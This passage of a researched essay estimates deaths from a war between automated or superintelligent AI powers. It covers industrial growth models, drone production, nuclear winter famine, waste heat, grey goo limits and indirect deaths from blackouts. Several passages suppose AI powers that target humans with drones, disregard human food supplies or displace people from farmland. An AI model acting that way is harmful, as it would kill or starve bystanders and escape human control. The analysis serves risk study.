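Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* the goods that production uses up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, *B* the equipment that each unit of output requires, and *g* the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that any mix of industries can sustain. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%.

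Binder sets out the steps in a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). These are his results for factories that run day and night with realistic downtime for maintenance. Each row includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers have to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
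| Mining and fossil fuels become more costly | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Deliveries and construction take time | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The estimated doubling time is about a year because industrial equipment can already reproduce itself about that fast. The American economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. More factories would also be useless without workers, but robots would supply that labor at little expense. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, an economy running day and night would double in about a year and a half, not counting the other delays.

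Fuel matters more, because cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning coal on that scale would ruin the climate. Binder finds that running everything on solar power with batteries would cut the growth rate to about 0.45 per year, even before accounting for construction delays, and he expects doubling times closer to two years than one. A power at war might keep burning coal anyway.

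The tables measure American industry in 2017, so this estimate has much better support than the comparison with rats. But it makes the large assumption that machines can do all the work. Binder argues that if people still had to handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. That seems right. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be correct.

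Binder also looks at how much better technology could speed up growth. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he sketches a solar grid designed to reproduce quickly, with thin panels that last one year. In about ten days, the grid could produce as much energy as was used to make it. After allowing for factories and delays, he estimates that energy supply could double about every two weeks. This gives some engineering support to the idea that doubling in weeks is possible without very small machines, but only for energy. Binder accepts that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, may slow the growth of the whole economy.

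### The first years, and growth during a war

An economy that automated tomorrow would take years to double, because it has too few of the industries that make machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses energy output as his best single measure of the economy's size. He finds that energy output could not double in the first two years, even if everyone reinvested as much as possible. On more realistic assumptions, the first doubling takes four to five years and the next takes about half as long.

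Weapons production could multiply sooner than energy production, because weapons are a small part of the economy and, in his model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Still, a power that went to war soon after automating would fight mostly with the industry it already had, while one that had ten years to prepare might have many times as much.

Binder thinks a country with an automated economy would produce more of every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, than any rival without one. A small country with robot factories could field more firepower than a much more populous country that relied on human workers. If output doubled every year, a state that started two years before its rival would produce four times as much.

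His growth rates are for a peacetime economy. A war would lower them, partly because making weapons uses capacity that could have built factories. If two equal powers could each double their industry every year by reinvesting everything, one that made weapons from the start would have four years' worth of its original output after four years. Its rival could build only factories for three years, grow eightfold, and then make twice as many weapons in the fourth year alone. But the rival would have no weapons at the end of the third year, and a power that expected an attack could not safely wait that long. Fear of war might therefore produce more weapons early on and fewer later.

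The enemy would also destroy factories. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, losing slightly less than 5% of all equipment and buildings each month would cancel growth, and smaller losses might be enough if they fell on an industry that all the others need. If both sides could do this, a long war might be fought with shrinking stocks, and the enormous numbers would apply only to a build-up before the war.

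### The limits that Epoch AI found

According to Denain and Rivière, the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) and 16 million drones in 2025. The average doubling time across these categories is about three years, but it varies widely. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months from a tiny base, drone production every 33 months, and robotic arm production every eight years.

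Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but the supply of precision reducers limits how many humanoid robots factories can build. These gears turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement at a joint. Factories make about three million planetary gearboxes, one type of reducer, each year. A humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current humanoid production. A rush of demand could raise the supply of reducers 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Building new factories would add six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West.

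The Epoch AI estimates are compatible with Binder's because they describe an earlier stage of automation. Denain and Rivière, who made them, assume that human engineers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Binder's model starts where all labour is already automated. He compares his results with theirs and finds the early years broadly similar, with his model passing 20 million robots in about the fourth year. The Epoch AI figures are the better guide to the years just before full automation, when a race between states might turn into a war. They are much less useful for an economy that superintelligent AI has been running for a decade.

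The shortage of reducers would also limit production of weapons less than production of robot workers, because drones have no jointed limbs that need them. Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. They consider 300 to 500 million a year ambitious but physically plausible, and a billion hard to reach because propeller production would have to expand so much.

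### One drone for every living person

Ukraine and Russia already build millions of drones, though nobody has reliable totals. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and would reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts estimate about 4 million for 2025 and 5 to 6 million for 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*. Zelensky may be counting factory capacity rather than actual output.

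The Russian figures differ even more. Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov claims Russia can make more than 15,000 small front-line drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year, according to the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence assessments cited by TechRadar give only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Yet Ukraine's commander-in-chief believes Russia plans to make 7.3 million in 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Росія планує виробити понад 7 мільйонів FPV-дронів у 2026 році* (2026).

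Take the analysts' 4 million as a starting point. After 11 doublings, yearly output would be

4 million × 2¹¹ ≈ 8.2 billion,

or about one drone for each living person. At one doubling a year, this takes 11 years. If the doubling time stayed at 33 months, it would take 30 years, and if it were two weeks, five months. With the accelerating growth in the earlier example, where the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, it would take five and a half years. Starting from Zelensky's 10 million saves only one doubling, so the uncertainty about current output matters much less than the uncertainty about growth.

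Drone production has lately been doubling more than once a year. Manturov says Russian output rose about thirtyfold in three years, which means it doubled about every seven months. Ukraine's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Human workers could achieve this growth without an industrial explosion because drones use a tiny share of the world's motors, batteries and chips. Once drones took a large share, production could grow only about as fast as the industries that supply it.

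There would be enough raw material to build one drone per person. At two kilograms each, 8.2 billion drones would weigh about 16 million tonnes, and the world already makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year. At a billion drones a year, a rate Epoch AI considers hard to reach by 2030, building them would take just over eight years. The world could therefore probably build that many without fully automated factories, though automation would make it quicker and cheaper.

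### Why the number of weapons does not give the number of deaths

American factories made about 40 billion rounds of small-arms ammunition during the Second World War, or about 17 for each of the about 2.3 billion people then alive. Very few of those rounds killed anyone.

Drones are more accurate than bullets, but most don't kill anyone either. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov claimed in July that drones had hit more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2026 and helped to kill or badly wound about 167,000 soldiers. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* reports the claim but warns that such figures are hard to verify. Ukraine probably built between 2.5 and 5 million drones in the first six months of 2026, or 15 to 30 for each soldier killed or badly wounded. Many drones only observe, and others miss, fail or hit equipment. The ratio might be lower against unprotected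 people, but these soldiers were close to the front and drone operators were looking for them.

Most small drones cannot travel far. In January, Ukraine's deputy defence minister described a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, which he hoped to extend to 100, according to Online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*. Some Ukrainian drones hit targets 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, but long-range models are much scarcer. Russia launched about 100 of them a day at Ukraine last year, while its factories can now make about 15,000 small drones a day. An attacker with eight billion small drones would still have to transport them to another continent before they could threaten anyone there.

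Defences also grow. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year, presumably long-range ones, and that Ukrainian military intelligence thinks the aim is to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Two automated powers could each make interceptors as fast as the other made drones, and if their industries grew at the same rate, neither might gain much. People in countries without automated factories would have no such protection from either power, and that could include most of the world's bystanders.

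Somebody or something also has to direct the weapons. As long as drones need human operators, the supply of operators limits how many can fly at once. Superintelligent AI would remove that limit, but it would still have to find its human targets and either stay in contact with its weapons or trust them to act alone.

Finally, the number of deaths depends on what the combatants choose to attack. At first, a power whose enemy doubles its industry every year has good reason to spare bystanders, because each drone sent after them is one fewer for the enemy's factories. This protection weakens as production grows. Once yearly output reaches one drone per person, eight or nine more doublings would let a power build one for every person on Earth in a single day, and using that day's output against bystanders would take almost nothing away from the war.

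## Whether Earth would stay habitable as a battlefield

A war could kill people its weapons never hit, by ruining the climate, air or land they depend on. Soot, heat, pollution, engineered organisms and self-replicating machines could each do this. The evidence for these dangers varies widely. Scientists have modelled nuclear winter for more than forty years, while nobody has built a self-replicating machine that could survive in the wild.

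### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter begins with fires. A nuclear explosion is hot enough to ignite buildings kilometres away, and its blast starts more fires in the buildings it wrecks. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the rising air can carry black soot above the rain clouds. Soot lower down falls or washes out within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years because sunlight heats it and makes it rise. The soot reduces the light reaching the ground, so the land cools, rainfall drops and harvests fail.

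The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from models. In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery scientists simulated six amounts of soot. The five smaller amounts came from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from a war involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China. Four of the six cases show the range:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
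|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model uses food data from 2010, when the countries it covers had 6.7 billion people. In the largest war, about 15 people starve for each one killed directly. Croplands cool by almost 15°C at most, whereas the whole planet was about 5°C cooler in the last ice age. Three to four years after the war, the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories. Even the smallest war cuts calorie production from these crops by 7%, which would be the largest fall since records began in 1961.

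Much of this toll depends on what people do. In the model, international food trade stops completely, and each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. If everyone shared food equally, wasted none, and ate the grain that now goes to livestock, there would be enough for all even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The model leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that grow without sunlight, which could lower the toll, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could raise it.

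In the model, more than a billion people would still have food after the largest war. Australia and New Zealand would do better than almost anywhere else, though refugees would probably head there. These results support RAND's view that a nuclear war would leave survivors, but they also suggest that most of humanity could die.

### How much soot would rise

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, examined each step from explosion to famine and found the greatest doubt in how cities would burn and how people would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire standards have changed. A blast can blow out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire. Rain might remove much of the soot before it rises high enough to last.

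The committee did no modelling and did not consider fallout, so it gives no death toll of its own. It proposed four war scenarios for future researchers to model, the largest with 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the famine study's largest case. It also noted that some earlier studies assumed states would fire their whole arsenals, when they would more likely fire about half.

Researchers mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, generally doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because severe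 cooling would weaken the case for being able to strike first. That may be true, but he accepts that neither side has been politically neutral, and we can't work out how much soot a burning city produces from scientists' motives.

Large forest fires provide some direct evidence. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated and lifted it as the models predict. But those fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the famine study, and they don't show how much soot would rise from a burning city. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

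A war between superintelligent powers might burn few cities if both sides had weapons precise enough to hit only data centres. If they did attack cities, automated factories could supply far more warheads than exist now. But the cooling caused by smoke from the fires would not grow in proportion to the number of warheads. The number of cities is limited, and the National Academies committee notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

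### Heat from industry

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, which is an average of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the planet's surface, that is

20 × 10¹² W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m².

The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. But a hundredfold rise in energy use would bring waste heat to 4 watts per square metre, about the same heating as a doubling of carbon dioxide. At the 2% yearly growth of the industrial era, that would take more than 230 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take

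log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years.

An industrial explosion would probably start more slowly than this. If the first two doublings took as long as Binder expects and each later one took a year, the hundredfold rise would take about 11 years.

Balbi and Lingam use a simple formula for the warming. Earth has to radiate as much energy as it takes in, and what it radiates increases with the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat is *Q*, sunlight is *S* (1,360 watts per square metre), and the planet reflects a share *A* of that sunlight (0.3), then the temperature rises from T₀ by

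ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1].

With a starting temperature of 15°C, or 288 kelvin, the formula gives these results:

| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.2°C | 6.6 |
| 510 | 20 | 6°C | 9 |
| 1,060 | 42 | 12°C | 10 |
| 4,300 | 172 | 42°C | 12 |

The last three rows correspond to thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research. Rapid warming of 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12°C of warming, large parts of the planet would become too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C of warming, Earth could begin to lose its water to space.

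The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so climate scientists expect about 3°C from a doubling of carbon dioxide, not 1.2°C. The oceans would delay the warming, though, because they heat up slowly.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, calculates how long growing energy use would take to heat Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. According to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, it would take 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. By the same equation, it would take about 14 years if energy use doubled every year, though in both cases people would die long before the surface got that hot.

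Waste heat could not make Earth unlivable in a short war, because energy use would first have to grow about a thousandfold. That could happen during a long build-up, in a long war if both sides built factories faster than they lost them, or after the war if the winner's industry kept growing.

Such growth also wouldn't have to heat the planet this much. Reflecting another 12% of incoming sunlight back to space would roughly cancel the heat from a thousandfold rise in energy use, though it would also dim the light that crops and solar panels need. A power could also move its industry off the planet. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a mostly conceptual essay, warns that this is harder than it sounds, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. Large computing clusters in orbit would need cooling fins covering several square kilometres.

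### Why solar power adds less heat

Coal, oil, nuclear fission and fusion all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is new heat. Solar power adds less, because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. It still adds some, because a dark panel also absorbs light that the ground or clouds would have reflected into space. Zhu and Zhu are therefore a little too generous in treating solar power as safe in this respect.

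Let *A* be the share of light that the planet reflects without the panel and *B* the share that the panel reflects. Balbi and Lingam show that each unit of energy the panel absorbs adds

(A − B) / (1 − B)

units of new heat. For a perfectly black panel and an *A* of 0.3, that is 0.3, or 30% of the heat from the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy.

The 30% figure assumes that the panel turns all the light it absorbs into electricity. If it converted only a fifth, it would add 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A typical nuclear plant adds about three, since roughly two-thirds of a reactor's heat never becomes electricity. Solar power would still add only about half as much heat as nuclear. The difference would be larger over dark forest or ocean and smaller over bright desert.

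Coal would be far worse than any of these, because its carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat long after the coal has burned. Burning fossil fuels at a hundred times today's rate would release more carbon dioxide in a year than the atmosphere now holds. A combatant that relied on coal could therefore ruin the climate well before its waste heat mattered much.

The main drawback of solar power is the space it takes up. If panels produce 40 watts of electricity per square metre, averaged over day and night, supplying a hundred times humanity's present energy use would require 50 million square kilometres of them. This is about a third of all land, and roughly the area that farms and pastures now occupy. A superintelligent power could float panels on the ocean or put them in deserts, but it might take farmland if that were quicker to build on. Losing farmland is how most people die in Critch and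 Tsimerman's story of robots that outbid humans for land, and it could happen with hardly any warming.

### Pollution and engineered organisms

Pollution is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the factories make and whether anyone cleans up after them. Factories filter their smoke and treat their waste mainly because pollution makes people nearby ill and governments object. A combatant racing to build weapons might skip these steps, especially in territory where it had no people of its own.

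Poisoned rivers and smog kill people near the source, and many people elsewhere would survive. Long-lived gases are more dangerous because they spread around the planet. Aluminium smelters and chip plants already leak small amounts of the potent greenhouse gases that worried RAND. An industry a thousand times larger, with nobody checking its emissions, might leak dangerous amounts.

Once released, engineered organisms could spread on their own, even after the two sides make peace. They might infect people, attack crops or livestock, or crowd out the plants that an ecosystem depends on. The nearest evidence comes from natural plant diseases and invasive species, which have ruined single crops and wiped out many local species but have never ended farming everywhere. Nobody knows how much more damage an organism designed by a superintelligence could do. A government would have to worry about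 the organisms reaching its own fields, but an AI power with no fields would not.

### Freitas's limits on self-replicating machines

The most extreme proposal involves microscopic machines that build copies of themselves out of living things, with a result often called "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) made what he described as the first quantitative study of how quickly this could happen. His calculations are about machines that nobody has built and that he thought very unlikely to arise by accident.

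A machine that copied itself in about 100 seconds, with each copy doing the same, could in theory turn the carbon in all living things into more machines in about two hours. The machines would first have to spread around the world, but somebody could release them in many places at once. A lack of oxygen would not slow them, since burning the whole biosphere would use up only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

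Heat would slow them down. Freitas estimates that machines like these would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of material they produced. Earth holds about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so the last and largest round of copying would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the machines were to warm the planet by no more than about 4°C, it could get rid of only about 10¹⁶ extra watts, or 500 times humanity's present energy use. The last round would therefore take

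5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly 20 months. Faster machines would heat the planet more and be easier to notice. Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would reveal every kind of outbreak he examined early enough for defenders to act.

The same limit would apply to useful machines. Freitas had already argued in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) that the planet's energy balance limits the total mass of tiny robots that can be active at once. This would also limit the size of a microscopic robot army.

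The 20-month estimate assumes that the machines stay cool enough to avoid attention, but a combatant that wanted to destroy its enemy quickly might not care about being noticed. By Freitas's figures, the last round would take about 12 days if the planet were allowed to heat up to the boiling point of water. In another of his examples, machines that run on air and sunlight go from blocking 1% of the light to all of it in three and a half hours, although sensitive dust monitors might detect them sooner.

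Soon after the paper appeared, the software engineer Peter McCluskey raised a further objection in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000), pointing out that killing a forest takes much less energy than turning it into machines. A machine that used a tenth of what it consumed and stored the rest could destroy life about ten times as fast as the heat calculation allows. He also notes that finding a threat early doesn't guarantee stopping it. People often spot wildfires and invasions early and still fail to contain them.

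Freitas accepts that deliberate destruction is the harder case. If machines first multiplied quietly and then attacked, defenders would have only the preparations they had already made. He calculates that checking every cell on Earth, except bacteria, about once a year would take roughly 1,000 cubic metres of microscopic monitors. That would be a small volume for an advanced industry to produce. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book, reports his conclusion that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort.

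War weakens the argument that defenders would detect an outbreak. Heat from factories and burning cities could hide it, and each side would try to destroy the other's satellites and sensors. Detection would also help only if the defenders cared about the places under attack, and two AI powers might protect their own machines and leave forests and farms undefended.

### What the combatants would lose

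Governments would suffer from most of these disasters because their people need food. Some scientists call the nuclear version "self-assured destruction", because a state could win a nuclear war without being hit and its people could still starve when their own harvests failed. Ross traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued in the 1980s that it made a first strike self-defeating. If both sides understood this, they would have a strong reason to avoid burning cities.

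An AI power would have less reason than a human one to avoid damaging the environment. It needs electricity, materials and a way to cool its computers, but not crops or clean air. Extreme heat would also harm people before it harmed the AI. Freitas notes that sapphire, one possible material for advanced machines, softens only at about 1,800°C. Today's chips often fail not far above 100°C, but a data centre that uses more energy for cooling can still run in a climate 12°C hotter, where a farmer working outdoors may not survive.

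But machines depend on the environment too. In the largest nuclear war in the famine study, sunlight over cropland falls by well over half, and the output of solar panels would fall by about the same proportion. An AI power that ran on solar energy would therefore have its own reason to avoid nuclear winter. One that ran on nuclear reactors would not, and might even gain if its rival depended on the sun. Swarms of self-replicating machines could also attack other machines. And an AI power that still relied on human mechanics and miners would struggle to repair its machines and get raw materials once those workers starved.

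Automation could also remove much of a government's reason for restraint. The famine researchers mention protein from microbes that feed on methane or hydrogen, which factories could produce without sunlight. A rich state with robot labour might make enough to feed its citizens through years of failed harvests, and cool their homes if the planet grew hotter. Its leaders could then risk a nuclear winter without expecting their own people to starve. People in countries without such factories would still depend on crops.

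## Deaths from the loss of power, supply chains and food

A war could kill millions of people who were never targeted, even if it left the climate intact. Most people depend on electricity for their water, medicine and food, and a power station that supplies an enemy's data centre may also supply the water pumps in a nearby town.

### What fails when the power goes out

Suppose a whole country loses power and nobody can repair the grid. Backup supplies would keep some services going for a while. These times are rough and vary a lot from place to place:

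| Service | When it fails | What delays the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | At once, in most cases | A few have generators |
| Mobile phones | Within hours | Batteries at the masts |
| Tap water and sewage | Hours to days | Water towers and backup pumps |
| Hospitals | Days | Generators and stored fuel |
| City food shops | About three days | Goods already in the city |
| Supply of medicines | Weeks | Stocks in pharmacies and warehouses |
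| Farming | One or two harvests later | Stored diesel and fertiliser |

Each failure makes others worse. Hospital generators need diesel, the trucks that deliver it need fuel, and refineries need electricity to make more. Without fuel for trucks, people in a city could go hungry even if a warehouse an hour's drive away was full of food.

People who rely on machines, such as home ventilators, would die first. Patients with kidney failure usually live for only a week or two without dialysis. Dirty water would then spread diarrhoea, which is especially dangerous for small children. Deaths from hunger would come later, because a healthy adult can survive for weeks with very little food.

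But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that spare equipment, other suppliers and emergency services can keep a failure in one place from spreading. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), engineer and physicist William Graham describes how a power line in the United States sagged onto a tree in August 2003 and set off a blackout across most of the Northeast. Protective equipment disconnected the system before anything broke, so power returned within two days, but about 90 more people than usual died in New York City.

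Puerto Rico had a much longer blackout after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and some homes had no power for almost a year. One study estimated that 2,975 more people died than expected in roughly the first five months, about 1 in 1,100 people. A household survey estimated 4,645, with an uncertainty range of about 800 to 8,500. Both figures include deaths from the storm itself. Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland, which a country at war might not.

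### Germany, Iraq, Yemen and Ukraine

Britain and its allies blockaded Germany from 1914 until July 1919. Germany's health office claimed in December 1918 that the blockade had killed 763,000 civilians, but a study ten years later put the number at 424,000. Those figures are about 1.1% and 0.6% of the population.

Historians also disagree about how far the blockade was to blame, because the German government made the shortage worse. It drafted farm workers and horses, and made explosives from nitrogen that farmers needed for fertiliser. Soldiers and munitions workers got larger rations than other people. About 70,000 patients in psychiatric hospitals died of hunger and related disease, partly because they could not buy food on the black market.

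In Iraq, bombing in early 1991 destroyed most of the country's electricity generating capacity. A Harvard team that visited afterwards forecast that 170,000 children would die, according to the Los Angeles Times' *170,000 Iraqi Children Face Death, Health Study Finds*. The team blamed the loss of power. Without it, Iraqis could not purify water or treat sewage, and hospitals could not treat curable illnesses. A larger team then surveyed households, clinics, power plants and waterworks for CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991). The household interviews suggested that about 47,000 more young children than usual had died from January to August. The team called for spare parts for the power and water systems as well as food and medicine.

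Zaidi (1994) attributes Iraq's health crisis to war damage, international sanctions and the political violence that followed the war. The fighting in 1991 killed about 3,500 civilians directly. One widely used estimate puts indirect deaths from the war and its aftermath at about 111,000, or about 0.6% of the population. Such estimates can be unreliable. Household surveys after 2003 found no sign of the huge rise in child deaths that Iraq's government had reported for the later sanctions years.

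Yemen imports most of its grain. Since 2015, fighting and restrictions on its ports have made food and fuel scarce. A study for the United Nations estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, about 60% of them indirect. The estimate comes from modelling how Yemen would have developed in peace rather than from counting deaths.

Ukraine has so far avoided mass death from lost power, although Russia has attacked its grid since October 2022. Attacks in 2024 knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. Engineers repaired lines quickly, and utilities cut off neighbourhoods in turn to keep power on at hospitals and waterworks. Nuclear plants supplied more than half of the remaining electricity. Neighbouring countries sold Ukraine power, and allies sent generators and transformers. Ukraine also grows far more food than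 it eats.

Most of these advantages depend on somewhere else being safe. In a war that damaged every large industrial country, there might be no transformers to send. Germany is the closer comparison for a country that cannot get help, though Germans lost only part of their food and never lost everything at once.

### How many people die indirectly for each direct death

The best-known ratios come from a 2008 report for the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative against armed violence. In it, the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, compares 13 conflicts. These are some of them:

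| Conflict | Indirect deaths for each direct death |
|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0 |
| Darfur, 2003–05 | 2.3 |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.3 |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 8.1 |
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 15.7 |

The Small Arms Survey explains the differences mainly by how healthy people were before the war, how quickly aid arrived, and how intense and long the fighting was. Kosovo had decent health care, a short war and a fast relief effort. As a cautious general figure, the Survey uses four indirect deaths for every direct death, which implies at least 200,000 indirect deaths a year from 2004 to 2007.

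Researchers can count deaths in a war by interviewing households about past deaths, recording deaths as they happen in clinics and refugee camps, or combining sources such as surveys and grave counts. They then estimate indirect deaths by subtracting direct deaths and the deaths expected in peacetime from the total, so a small error in the expected deaths can greatly change the result. In two regions of southern Sudan, the Small Arms Survey used a wartime rate of 0.58 deaths per 10,000 people a day and a peacetime rate of 0.50. If the true peacetime rate were 0.54, the number of extra deaths would fall by half.

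Direct deaths can be just as uncertain. For all of southern Sudan from 1999 to 2005, the researchers found reports of only 1,381 violent deaths among about 427,000 extra deaths. That would be about 300 indirect deaths for each direct one, although the main comparison gives nine. War also makes deaths harder to record. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that damage to hospitals in Gaza has made it difficult to verify deaths and identify the dead.

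Different methods can produce different results even for the same country. The Small Arms Survey found three indirect deaths for each direct death in Iraq from 2003 to 2007. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, a national household survey, covers a longer period and found more violent deaths than indirect ones.

*How Death Outlives War* (Savell, 2023), from Brown University's Costs of War project, gives a much larger total. It estimates 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths in the post-9/11 war zones, and at least 4.5 million deaths in all. But Common Dreams reports that the indirect figure is a rough estimate made by multiplying direct deaths by four, so it assumes the Geneva ratio and doesn't confirm it. Savell accepts that the exact number is unknown.

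To predict deaths in a war between robot armies, it would be better to start with which services would fail and for how long. None of these ratios would help, because such a war might cause no direct deaths to multiply.

### Farming after a worldwide loss of industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimate how much food the world could grow if electricity failed everywhere. Several of them work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The paper models corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat.

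They divide the world's farmland into squares up to about nine kilometres wide and compare yields in places that use different amounts of nitrogen, pesticide, irrigation and machinery. They also allow for differences in climate and soil. For each crop, the model has the form

ln(yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where each *x* is an input or a local condition and each β measures its effect. Because the model uses the logarithm of the yield, losses multiply. If losing irrigation cuts a yield by 40% and losing fertiliser cuts it by 30%, the farm keeps 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of its crop.

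The world's stored diesel would run farm machinery for about a year, but leftover nitrogen fertiliser would cover only about 12% of normal use in that time. Pumps that need electricity or fuel would stop immediately. From the second year, farmers would have no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticides, and would have to work the land by hand and with cattle.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after supplies run out |
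|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

North America loses 48% after supplies run out, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses only about 26% because its farms use fewer industrial inputs.

The true losses would probably be larger. The model has no data on whether farmers could get seed or knew how to work without machines, and many modern crop varieties grow well only with plenty of fertiliser. An earlier review of the evidence suggested a drop of 60%. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021) reports a drop of 34% to 43% from a version of the model, so the result also depends on choices about the data. The model predicts that rice would grow better without pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues find this surprising and suspect that poorly matched data caused it. The model also compares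 farms that have had years to adjust to their inputs, while a war would take the inputs away suddenly.

Even a 48% loss would leave just enough food for everyone if people ate nearly all of the remaining crops themselves and somebody could deliver them. Farms now grow about 5,900 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day, but much of that goes to animals, fuel and waste. Losing 48% would leave about 3,100, and the average person needs about 2,350.

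Delivering food is the harder problem. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport still works and do not estimate deaths. Later modelling of food trade suggests most countries would lose a quarter to a half of their imports of the main crops after such a failure. Governments might cut trade further by banning exports to protect their own people. The world's food reserves normally last four to seven months, so the countries most dependent on imports would have little time to find other suppliers.

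### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

Several witnesses have told the US Congress that a long national blackout could kill most Americans. They usually mean a blackout caused by an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion or a solar storm that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. Pry (2014) testified that an EMP could kill "9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. A year later, *The EMP Threat* (Pry, 2015) gave nine in ten as a maximum, using the words "up to".

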